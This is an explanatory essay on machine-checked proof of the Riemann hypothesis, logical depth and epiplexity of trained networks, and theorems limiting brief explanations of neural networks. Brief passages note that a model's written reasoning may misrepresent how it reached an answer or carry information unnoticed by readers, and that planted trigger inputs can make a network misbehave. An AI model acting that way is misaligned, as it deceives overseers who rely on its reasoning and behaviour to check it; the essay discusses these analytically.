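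To make a proof clear, mathematicians often prove less than the full theorem. A footnote in Alpöge's announcement sketched a new proof of a theorem of Pierre Deligne's related to the Riemann hypothesis, and somebody posted a longer AI-generated account of it. *On an elementary proof of Weil II* (2026) rewrites that account for human readers. It treats only one case, which contains the main argument, and leaves readers to adapt the proof to the general theorem.

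By early December, several attempts to explain the main proof had reached a similar point. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated 2 December, builds on the original code, Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide. It gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average of a weighted sum over certain primes, but leaves one arithmetic bound underived. The day before, hundreds of mathematicians had crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

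Rubinstein and Holtz both leave gaps in the hard arithmetic estimate, where most of the new ideas are. Most of the parts they explain fully are ones number theorists already knew how to handle. Their accounts are much shorter than 76,000 lines of Lean partly because they omit what is hardest to explain, so their length is poor evidence of how short a complete, readable proof could be. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

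### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can grasp and share, because only then does it give a mathematician her own reason to believe the theorem without taking anybody's word for it. A formal proof makes every step explicit and lets a machine check it, but it can still fail to convey any idea. They suggest that the flood of machine-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof.

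One reply is that a proof can be correct without being understood. The Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof and, in the same statement, looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. If a proof has to be intelligible, Alpöge's files weren't a proof when he released them, although they already established the theorem beyond reasonable doubt. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that the files only gave strong evidence that a proof exists, and that the proof will be the readable text somebody eventually writes. The dispute would then be largely about the word "proof", since both sides agree that the theorem is true and that the explanation is still missing.

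Intelligibility is also a matter of degree. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. Hardly anyone has followed all of it, and mathematicians accept it largely on each other's word. A readable text also doesn't guarantee a correct argument. On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another attempted proof appeared, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

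De Toffoli and Duede have better support for their claim about what mathematicians want. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao called for less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on digesting the solution, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Woodward's account helps identify what the right proof would add. Nobody can intervene on the prime numbers, but mathematicians can ask what would happen if the zeta function lacked one of its properties. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function with the same kind of symmetry about the critical line but with some zeros off it. Unlike the zeta function, theirs can't be written as a product over the primes. An explanation of the Riemann hypothesis should therefore show where the argument fails for their function. The outline already suggests an answer, because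 the proof starts from sums over primes that their function doesn't have. It is harder to see whether the chain of theta lifts has to be about √x long and, if so, why. Confirming that the code is correct doesn't help answer either question.

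## How can a neural network be short to specify and long to produce?

A few hundred lines of code can train a neural network that fills over a hundred gigabytes. Nobody knows how to get from the code to the finished network without doing the training, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. *Logical depth*, a quantity the physicist Charles Bennett defined in 1988, suits objects of this kind. It is roughly the time needed to produce an object from its shortest description.

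### Why the shortest program isn't enough

*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) lists the definitions Bennett considered. The simplest was the running time of the shortest program that outputs the object, but this definition fails when a slightly longer program is much faster. Suppose the shortest program for some string is 1,000 bits long and runs for a billion years, while a program that just contains the string and prints it is 1,005 bits long and finishes at once. Saving five bits is poor evidence that the string came from a billion years of computation, because a few in every hundred random strings could be shortened that much by luck.

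Bennett therefore added an allowance, s. An object is *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. A compressible program contains coincidences that a shorter program would explain. If someone wrote programs by tossing coins, one that can be compressed by 20 bits would turn up about a million times less often than its compressed version. So if an object is deep with 20 bits of significance, any quick account of its origin has to assume a one-in-a-million coincidence.

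Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) proved in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* that, for some infinite sequences of strings, increasing the allowance by one bit changes depth from growing faster than any computable function to being computable.

A perfect crystal is shallow, because "repeat this arrangement of atoms" is a short, fast program. A record of a million coin tosses is shallow too, because a program that contains the record can print it immediately.

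The first million cells of Rule 30's centre column are probably deep. A program that lists them in full is about a million bits long, but it can be compressed to almost nothing because the rule generates the same cells. So if there is no shortcut to running the rule, the column is deep with nearly a million bits of significance. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett gave the second million digits of pi as a similar case, and noted that nobody had proved them deep either.

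An old object is not necessarily deep. Bennett's example was an old rock, which is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate everything that happened to it. A fossil is deep because it is unlikely to have arisen without a long evolution.

### The slow growth law

Bennett proved the *slow growth law*, which *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives in two parts. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

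The reason is fairly simple. Suppose x is shallow, so that some fast program produces it and has little redundancy. Suppose also that a second program, short and fast, turns x into y. Running one after the other produces y quickly, and the joined program has at most slightly more redundancy than the first program had. So y is shallow as well. (The exact theorem allows some slack in both the running time and the number of bits.)

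Copying a deep object can still be quick. A single bacterium in a flask of nutrients soon becomes billions, but most of the depth was already in the first one. Similarly, someone can download a trained network in an hour, or adapt it to a new task in a day, because the months of computation are already done.

The law also implies that a network can't be much deeper than the time its training took, but the network could be far shallower. For example, if an engineer set the size of every adjustment to zero, a long training run would use just as much electricity and leave the network unchanged. To show that a network is deep, we would have to show that no equally simple process could have produced it faster.

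### The accounts of one training run

Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because anyone can download its *weights*, the numbers that determine what it outputs for a given text. Before training, a pseudorandom generator sets the weights from a short number called the seed. The training program goes through a huge collection of text divided into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). It has the network predict each token from the ones before it, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error.

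| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Training code, in a basic version | 600 lines |
| Random seed | a few bytes |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes |
| Finished weights | 70 billion numbers, or 140 gigabytes |
| Training computation | 6 × 10²⁴ operations |

The figure for code comes from nanoGPT, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains smaller models of the same general kind. Meta's own code is certainly longer, partly because it must coordinate thousands of chips. The figure for computation uses the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token. At a trillion operations a second, the computation would take about 200,000 years. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) rounds the figure to 10²⁵ operations.

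The training code, training text and random seed together determine a network's weights, as long as the chips do their arithmetic in the same order each time, because rounding errors depend on that order.

### Trillions of tokens are not a short specification

The obvious objection is that the recipe is much longer than the weights it describes. The ingredients in the table include 60 terabytes of text, over 400 times the size of the weights, so a program that simply printed the weights would be both shorter and faster.

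One reply is to treat the training text as given. In Bennett's terms, an object y is deep relative to x if every nearly shortest program that computes y from x is slow. Given the text, the code and the seed are a very short description of the weights, and the only known way to get the weights from that description is to run the training. This claim is reasonable, but it is weaker than saying the network has a short description.

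Specifying a network's weights doesn't take most of the text it was trained on. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a way to compress a network by recording a training run in which a student network learns from a teacher network's samples. The samples only have to follow the teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't matter which ones the student sees. Suppose the student gives "yes" and "no" equal odds of being the next token, and the teacher gives "yes" 60%. Recording a particular token takes about one bit. Supplying one that follows the teacher's odds takes about 0.03 bits on average, plus an overhead that becomes negligible when many tokens are coded together. This works because the sender and receiver can both generate the same list of random samples from the student, so the sender only has to specify which sample to use.

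The length of this code depends on how much the student had to learn, not on the number of weights or the unpredictability of the text. It compressed networks much further than earlier methods had, and its advantage grew with the size of the network. But the receiver has to repeat the student's training to recover the weights. The shortest known description is therefore slow to decode, as we'd expect if the network were a deep object. This doesn't prove that the network is deep, because someone may yet find a code that is just as short but quick to decode.

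Finzi and colleagues also estimate the length of such a description with a rougher method, which adds up how much worse the network predicted each token during training than the finished network would have. Combined with a published formula for how language models improve with more text, this method gives about 80 gigabytes for a model like Llama 3 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The method usually gives figures several times higher than requential coding, and the formula comes from smaller models, so 80 gigabytes is probably too high, though even a tenth of that would be hard to call short.

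Much of that length must be facts that nobody could derive from anything shorter. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often held by children or clowns, and red in a famous song. A network full of such facts can still be deep in Bennett's sense, because adding random digits to an object hardly changes its depth. Genomes similarly contain many accidents of evolution alongside evidence of a very long history. So the objection refutes the claim that a network is short to specify, but not the claim that it is long to produce.

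### When the rules replace the data

The objection is much weaker for AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. It plays against itself, using a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions. The training program then adjusts the network to predict the results of those games and the moves that a deeper search selected. The improved network plays the next games, and the process repeats.

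Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and that the training method also fits in a short program. The resulting network has tens of millions of weights and took thousands of hours of processor time to produce. A program that printed those weights would be megabytes long, nearly all of it redundant, because the rules, the method and a seed determine the same weights. The network is therefore deep with a huge number of bits of significance, unless an equally simple method could produce it much faster.

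Depth is uncomputable, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. Someone could in principle prove that an object is deep, with effort that grows exponentially, but could never prove that one is shallow, because a very short and very slow program for it might always turn up. *Feasible Depth* develops weaker versions for limited kinds of machine. These keep a slow growth law, but they apply to infinite sequences, not to a particular file of weights. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimated the complexity of weights and found that it fell as networks learned, but this is an estimate of length, not of the time a short description would take to run. Claims that AlphaZero or a language model is deep therefore rest on argument rather than measurement.

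A short program can, in principle, play chess perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end and working backwards from the results. No computer could finish that search, so a player with limited time needs something longer that runs faster, such as AlphaZero's network.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues call the length of that longer program *epiplexity*. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

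length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. When the sum of the two terms is smallest, the length of the program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer with that much time can extract. The second term is then the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because "all outcomes are equally likely" is a short program and a longer one does no better. In practice, the researchers estimate both quantities by training neural networks on the data.

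They tested the idea on cellular automata. Networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

- Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so 48 steps only shift the row sideways. The networks learned this quickly, and both quantities were low.
- Under Rule 30 they made no progress. The entropy was as high as it could be and the epiplexity was close to zero.
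- Under Rule 54 they kept improving as they received more computation, and the epiplexity was high.

Rule 54 is centre XOR (left OR right), which is Rule 30's formula with the left and centre cells exchanged. The two formulas are equally short and take equally long to run, yet Rule 54 produced a lot of learnable structure and Rule 30 produced none. In a separate test, networks learned to run Rule 30 forward for eight steps, so the obstacle at 48 steps was probably the number of steps. As with Wolfram's networks, the failure shows only that these networks found no shortcut.

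Rule 30 also shows that epiplexity and depth are different. If the rule has no shortcut, its centre column is deep, but an observer without time to run the rule finds nothing to learn in the column.

In another experiment with Rule 54, networks had to predict the row after 64 steps. Some predicted it directly, while others first wrote out an intermediate row for every four steps. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning about the small moving patterns that Rule 54 produces and what happens when they collide. Past a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. An observer without enough time to use this short description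 has to learn a longer set of regularities.

A network may also need to learn computations that the process behind its data never performed. In one test, the researchers ran Rule 30 for four steps and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The network had to guess at these cells, whereas the program that generated the data did not. The network's predictions eventually became as good as they could be, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the network were trying every possibility. Its epiplexity also grew as more cells were hidden.

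Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its usefulness. In the researchers' comparison, web text had higher epiplexity than chess games or small images, which fits the wide range of tasks language models can do. But *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which builds on this work, reports that how well an observer can predict a network's internal representation sometimes diverges from how well another learner can use it.

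### What the recipe explains

Lillicrap and Kording proposed that, at least for now, understanding a network should mean understanding how it came about: its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), the objective it was trained on, and the rule that adjusts its weights. These fit on a few pages, and people who know them can build new networks and predict some effects of changing them. The weights take most of their information from the world, which is complicated, so Lillicrap and Kording doubted that any compact account of them could also work. They contrasted networks with a gas, where temperature and pressure can stand in for countless atoms because the atoms are interchangeable, unlike the connections in a trained network.

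The recipe does explain a good deal. If someone asks why a language model can write French, the answer is that its training text contained a lot of French and that predicting French text well requires knowing the language. This meets Woodward's standard, since a model trained without French would lack the ability. (Whether the objective alone can explain what a system does is a further question.)

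Even for general abilities, we can know a network's training recipe without knowing what it will produce. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation. The network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but by the end of the run it could solve new ones. The architecture, objective and learning rule stayed the same throughout, so they can't by themselves explain why the network generalised only late in the run.

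The recipe is even less help in explaining a single output. A network that labels one photograph "cat" and another "dog" has the same training history in both cases, so that history alone can't explain why the labels differ. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that nobody could say how such a network distinguishes cats from dogs.

The direct way to test whether a particular training document led a model to give a wrong answer is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the answers. For Llama 3 70B, one such test would take as much computation as generating about 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Rerunning the finished model with a changed question, or with a change made inside the network while it works on the answer, takes almost no computation by comparison. These experiments take the weights as given, and they can show how the network reached its answer without retracing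 how training produced those weights.

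## Is there a proof that large neural networks cannot be briefly explained?

Several theorems show that no short explanation can reproduce everything a sufficiently complex neural network does. None of them rules out a short explanation of the behaviour people care about, and it is often unclear whether a given network is complex enough for the theorems to apply.

### Counting functions

A device that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and answers yes or no has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of inputs. A complete list of its answers therefore has 1,024 entries, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible lists. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs are 1,000 bits or less, so at most one device in eight million has a description 24 or more bits shorter than its full list of answers. For a device that answers yes or no about pictures of 1,000 black or white pixels, the full list has about 10³⁰¹ entries, and hardly any such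 device has a description much shorter than that.

Approximate explanations of these typical functions also have to be long. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that for almost every function, any explanation below a certain length is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao puts that length at nearly the full list of answers. That can't be right, because a description that lists 60% of the answers and gives the more common answer for the rest is wrong on at most 20% of inputs. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% as long as the list, which for the pictures is still far more than anyone could write down.

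But no neural network computes a typical function. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes, or about 10¹² bits, and anyone who has them can work out what the model does with any input. A picture classifier of the same size could also be described in about 10¹² bits, far fewer than the 10³⁰¹ needed for a typical function. Every function that such a network can compute is therefore in the tiny minority that the counting argument doesn't cover.

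Counting files of weights instead would not prove that large networks lack brief explanations. Most files of 10¹² bits are incompressible, but many different files compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the file but not the network's behaviour. Training also doesn't choose files at random, and there is evidence that it favours simple functions.

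### The complexity gap theorem

Rao's main theorem, the *complexity gap theorem*, applies to every function. Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f. The complexity of each is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The theorem states that if g is simpler than f by more than a fixed constant, the two give different outputs for at least one input.

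The proof is short. If g matched f on every input, g's program would also compute f. Then f would be no more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem guarantees only a single error. Suppose a network reads a 100-digit binary number and reports whether it is even, but gives the wrong answer for 1,000 scattered numbers. A complete description has to identify these exceptions, which takes about 90,000 bits. The description "it reports whether the number is even" is far shorter and is wrong for about one input in 10²⁷. If the exceptions are accidents, probably nobody will ever come across one. If somebody planted them as secret passwords that make the network misbehave, they are the most important fact about it. The theorem applies equally to both cases, so it doesn't show whether the errors matter.

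Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations, and negligible error. The gap theorem alone is too weak to support this, since most regulators would consider an error on one input in 10²⁷ negligible.

The theorem is also hard to apply to a real network. It concerns the complexity of the function the network computes, and a network with billions of weights may compute a simple function. To show that a network has no complete explanation shorter than a megabyte, someone would have to prove that no program under a megabyte computes the same function. By the argument behind Chaitin's theorem, no one can prove such a claim from the standard axioms of mathematics for lengths beyond a few kilobytes.

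Rao tries to get a stronger result for smooth functions, whose output changes only slightly when the inputs change slightly. One can describe any smooth function approximately by dividing the range of each input into, say, ten parts and listing one value for each combination. With 100 inputs, the list has 10¹⁰⁰ values. This shows only that a description never has to be longer than that. Rao also states that, for every smooth function, any explanation of a given length must have at least a certain amount of error. The function that returns its first input and ignores the others is a counterexample. It is smooth, and one line describes it exactly, however many inputs there are.

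### A conflict between four conditions

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) also considers how well the AI performs its task. It argues that four conditions can't all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well there, people can interpret the explanation of its behaviour, and the explanation is completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any precision.

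Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang rely only on the fact that nobody can interpret something too long to read. By their figures, a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. The weights of Llama 3 70B, together with the code that runs them, are a completely faithful explanation of the model, but they would take nearly 280 years to read.

The theorem concerns a question x and a right answer y. If the model gives that answer with probability Q, then

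log₂(1/Q) + length of the explanation ≥ length of the shortest program that turns x into y,

where all lengths are in bits and the inequality ignores a constant and a logarithmic term. The proof turns the explanation into a program for producing the answer. Anyone with the explanation can calculate the probability of each possible answer and use these probabilities to construct a code in which likelier answers have shorter code words. The code word for the right answer takes about log₂(1/Q) bits. Together, the explanation, the code word and a standard decoder reproduce the answer, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so.

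For instance, suppose the right answer is an incompressible string of 1,000 bits and the model gives it with probability 1/8. The code word takes only 3 bits, so the explanation has to supply nearly all of the other 997.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The shortest program that prints an answer is never much longer than the answer, because the program can simply contain it. So if a question has a one-page answer, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than a page.

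A complex environment also doesn't always require a long explanation. Suppose the right output is a fresh series of 1,000 coin tosses each time. Nearly every such series is incompressible, so this environment counts as complex. But the best possible model gives every series the same probability, and one line explains that model completely. The bound is large only when the answers are complex and the model can still predict them. In Suzuki and Wang's example, the answer is always the same incompressible string.

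A model can predict such an answer only if it has memorised it. The same proof gives a much larger bound if we treat a long list of questions as one question. If a model can reproduce a million people's unrelated ten-digit phone numbers, a complete explanation of the model has to contain those numbers, which take up about 33 million bits, or four megabytes. Language models have memorised many unrelated facts, so a complete explanation of one would surely be long.

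But a long explanation can be easy to understand. "It looks up the name and gives the number next to it" would explain the phone-number model well, and the four megabytes of numbers are just data. Suzuki and Wang argue that a long explanation can be interpretable only if it is regular, in which case a short one would also exist. A phone book is a counterexample, since its numbers are irregular but anyone can understand how it works.

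They conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and instead explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This is sensible advice, and they acknowledge that their theorem sets no limit on slightly unfaithful explanations.

### How hard is it to find an explanation?

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Many results about this difficulty concern explanations of a single decision in terms of its inputs. A *sufficient reason* is a set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. A *contrastive reason* is a set of inputs that someone could change to get a different decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who has high debts or a low income. For an applicant with both, the debts alone are a sufficient reason for the refusal, while the debts and the income together are a contrastive one.

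Pablo Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the smallest contrastive reason for a neural network's decision is NP-hard (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026, *Unifying Formal Explanations*). A fast method that always worked could be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, such as finding the shortest route through many towns, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is probably harder still. Even checking a proposed one means confirming that no setting of the other inputs changes the decision, and 100 other yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ settings.

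Researchers have also relaxed the requirement so that a sufficient reason has to preserve the decision only with a certain probability. Bassan and colleagues prove that this helps explain a model's decisions in general but doesn't make single decisions easier to explain. An alarm that rings if either of two sensors is on shows why. Each sensor is on half the time, and today only sensor A is on.

- With neither sensor known, the chance that the alarm rings is 75%. Learning that B is off lowers it to 50%, so adding a true fact has made the explanation of today's alarm worse.
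- Averaged over all days, the corresponding score rises from 62.5% to 75% when we include B. Adding an input can never lower this average.

For a general explanation, we can therefore start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time, keeping each one whose removal would push the score below the target. The result contains no unnecessary inputs. Bassan and colleagues show that this takes reasonable time even for neural networks, as long as the average is over a fixed set of data. The method fails for single decisions, because removing two inputs together may work when removing either one alone doesn't. They also prove that in the worst case no fast method can guarantee an explanation whose size is within a fixed factor of the smallest possible.

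Other hardness results concern *circuits*, small parts of a network that produce particular behaviours. Many researchers hope to explain networks by finding these circuits. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reported a proof that understanding circuits remains computationally hard even with many practical obstacles removed, and that approximation doesn't avoid the problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, divided the task of finding circuits into separate questions and found many of them intractable, but some more modest ones tractable.

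All these results concern the worst case, which can be a network that we already understand. Someone could build a network that checks the rows, columns and boxes of a completed sudoku grid and reports whether the grid is correct. For a grid full of mistakes, the smallest contrastive reason is the smallest set of cells that one could change to get a correct grid. Finding it for a huge puzzle may take an enormous search, even though we know exactly how the network works. The search is hard because of the puzzle, and it would be just as hard if an ordinary program checked the grid.

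Trained networks may also be much easier to analyse than networks designed to encode a hard puzzle. Engineers routinely solve NP-hard problems with thousands of variables because the cases they meet have helpful structure. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which the hardness results allow as long as it need not be fast for every network. Experiments are needed to find out whether circuits in large language models are easy to find.

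### Solutions that happen to work

Wolfram reaches a pessimistic conclusion in a different way, by looking at how training finds its solutions. His *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) describes experiments with very simple learning systems. The main example, the *rule array*, is a grid like a cellular automaton's, except that each cell at each step can follow either of two rules. Training repeatedly changes the rule of one randomly chosen cell and keeps the change if the result is no worse.

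In one test, the pattern grown from a single black cell had to survive for exactly 30 steps. Training succeeded after trying 1,705 changes and keeping 780 of them. Wolfram also trained arrays to compute simple mathematical functions. Different runs produced different arrays, and he couldn't recognise a mechanism in most of them. He concluded that training picks out pieces of irreducible computation that happen to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism step by step. He therefore thinks there is usually no general explanation of why those pieces give the right results. He expects that requiring machine learning to be understandable would prevent most of its successes.

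Wolfram's experiments show that a simple search can find solutions that look messy. But he infers irreducibility from how complicated the patterns look, and doesn't show that the trained arrays have no shortcut. An array that computes the Rule 30 function has only eight possible inputs, and "left XOR (centre OR right)" gives its output for all of them. This formula completely explains what the array computes, even if the way it does so is hard to follow.

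Some of his own results also count against the claim that understandable systems must be less powerful. He used the formula for Rule 30 to construct an array that a person can follow. It was considerably larger than the arrays produced by training, but it computed the same function. This increase in size could still be prohibitive in a large network, but these experiments don't show how the extra size scales.

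The result also depended on the training method. Starting from a uniform array, Wolfram tried every possible change at each step and made the best one. This gave a slow but orderly solution to the survival problem, but the same method got stuck on a mathematical function. So the messiness comes partly from the random search, and real neural networks learn by a different method.

Wolfram allows that trained networks may still contain useful pockets of reducibility. *On AI "Black Boxes"*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, used his argument to warn that regulations requiring perfect explainability are unlikely to age well. That warning doesn't depend on irreducibility, because a model that has memorised millions of facts cannot be explained both briefly and perfectly.

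### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026) makes a stronger claim about large language models in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. Cheng compares these models with *expert systems*, programs popular in the 1980s that followed if-then rules engineers had collected by interviewing specialists.

1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model.
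2. There would then be a set of rules, readable by humans, that described its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the abilities that set language models apart are exactly the ones no readable rules can capture.

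The argument changes the meaning of "expert system" between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 covers every readable set of rules that could exist, while the evidence for step 4 concerns only those that people have written. Someone in 1980 could have argued in the same way that no chess program would ever beat the world champion, since every program so far had been weaker. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that any readable set of rules leaves something out, not that the missing part is the valuable part.

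Cheng also argues that rules are discrete, while skills depend on many continuously varying quantities that all affect each other. For example, a cook cutting up an ox adjusts the angle of the knife to the gap between the bones, and that gap depends on how deep the knife already is. But a language model runs on a digital computer, and its weights and arithmetic are a finite set of discrete rules that reproduce its abilities exactly. Nobody can read them all because there are too many, and Cheng had set out to deny that quantity is the obstacle.

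The paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model can't fully explain itself. The theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but a system can still contain a complete description of itself. For example, some programs print their own code.

The history of expert systems shows that specialists often can't put what they know into rules, even with decades of effort. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will explain language models by introspection. Researchers who study a network can inspect and change every part of it, an advantage that the engineers who built expert systems didn't have. Cheng accepts that such research is valuable for understanding particular behaviours and reducing the most dangerous gaps in our knowledge.

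### How many steps can a transformer take?

Most language models are *transformers*, which process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, using the lists for the tokens before it. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and runs each of them once to choose the next token, however long the text is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a *threshold circuit* of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, provided the transformer's numbers have limited precision. A threshold circuit consists of simple gates, each of which turns on when enough of its inputs are on. Longer inputs may need more gates but not more layers.

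This result is relevant to irreducibility because Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. If some problems in P are inherently sequential, as most complexity theorists believe, then no transformer of this kind can predict Rule 110 in a single pass for rows and times of every size. Adding width doesn't remove the limit. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) overstated what is known about Rule 110, but its claim that more parallel computation can't replace more sequential steps on inherently serial problems is better supported.

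A transformer can take more steps by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so it can continue from there, as Finzi and colleagues' networks did with Rule 54. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that, under certain assumptions about their design, transformers that write out enough intermediate text can solve every problem in P.

For Llama 3 70B, this means that any chain of calculation longer than 80 layers has to pass through the written text. The numbers from the last layer affect the first layer of a later pass only through the choice of token, which carries at most 17 bits because there are about 128,000 tokens. A single pass therefore can't run a million steps that each depend on the one before, as they do when we run Rule 30 directly.

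A single pass can still be very hard to explain, because each layer has more than 800 million weights and performs a huge number of operations at once. Since depth is limited, the difficulty of explaining one pass comes mainly from the amount of parallel computation, while long serial calculations leave a written record that investigators can read and rerun. The limit on depth doesn't imply that the result could be reached with less computation.

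That record may not reliably describe the calculation. A model can write a plausible argument for an answer it reached in another way, and its choice of words may carry information that a reader doesn't notice. Developers can also design models that pass their internal numbers directly from one step to the next, so a long calculation can run without any text in between.

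## Are learned and engineered systems mostly open to shortcuts?

There is a good case that the systems people train or build are unusually open to shortcuts, though Wolfram thinks that trained neural networks mostly work by irreducible computation.

1. A system that learns from samples can handle new cases only if what it learned is simpler than a table of cases.
2. Training favours simple functions, and engineers can shrink trained networks a great deal at little cost.
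3. Short formulas predict how well a network will do before anyone trains it.
4. Systems that evolve, or that people build in stages, tend to consist of nearly independent parts that one can study separately.

In this argument, "simple" can mean that a system can be described in fewer bits, that its results take less computation to find, or that people can follow how it works. A system can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. Rule 30, for example, has a short description but no known shortcut. Much of the evidence that learned and engineered systems are mostly open to shortcuts concerns the length of their descriptions.

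### Learning from half a table

The complete table of behaviour for a device with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output has 128 answers. If a learner sees 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ possible tables match those answers, and for any input combination it hasn't seen, exactly half of those tables give yes as the answer. A learner with no preference among the tables can therefore only guess the remaining answers. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) confirmed this by simulation in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

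A learner that does better must favour some tables over others. If it gets all 128 answers right, the learning method and the 64 training answers together reproduce the whole table, which therefore needs only 64 bits once the method is given. If it makes six mistakes on the new cases, listing them takes about 30 more bits, which is still a saving. (The method has to be fixed in advance, since one that already contained the answers could reproduce any table.)

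So successful generalisation implies a shorter description of the table. But recovering the table from that description means repeating the training, so the argument doesn't show that the answers are quick to compute or that anyone can follow how the learner reaches them.

### Why networks favour simple functions

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) explain in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* why many systems should have this kind of preference. Suppose any fixed procedure turns inputs into outputs, such as the one that turns a network's weights into a table of answers, and a random input produces the output x with probability P. Anyone who has the procedure can run it on every input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and build the kind of code that Suzuki and Wang's proof uses, in which x takes about log₂(1/P) bits. If the procedure is simple, x has a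 description of about that length, so an output whose shortest description is K bits can't have a probability much above 2⁻ᴷ.

Since nobody can compute K in general, they replace it with an estimate K̃ based on a compression program, which gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the procedure but not on x. This limit fitted models of RNA folding, plant growth and financial trading well. For RNA strands of 55 units, fewer than 0.1% of the possible folded shapes account for half of all sequences.

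The formula does not apply to procedures that often produce outputs like the digits of pi, which have a short description but look random to a compression program. Rule 30's centre column is another such output, so preferring short descriptions does not mean avoiding irreducible computation.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested the idea on small neural networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their networks had seven yes-or-no inputs and two layers of 40 neurons. They chose the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded which function each network computed. They estimated from a fitted curve that the most common function would appear about once in every 89 networks. If all 2¹²⁸ possible functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly not have seen any function twice. The common functions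 all compressed well, and functions with short logical formulas also tended to be more common.

Results for networks with random weights may not hold for trained ones, so Mingard and colleagues trained similar networks on 64 answers and tested them on the other 64. They weakened the preference for simplicity in some networks by starting from more widely spread weights. These networks made many more mistakes than the others on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

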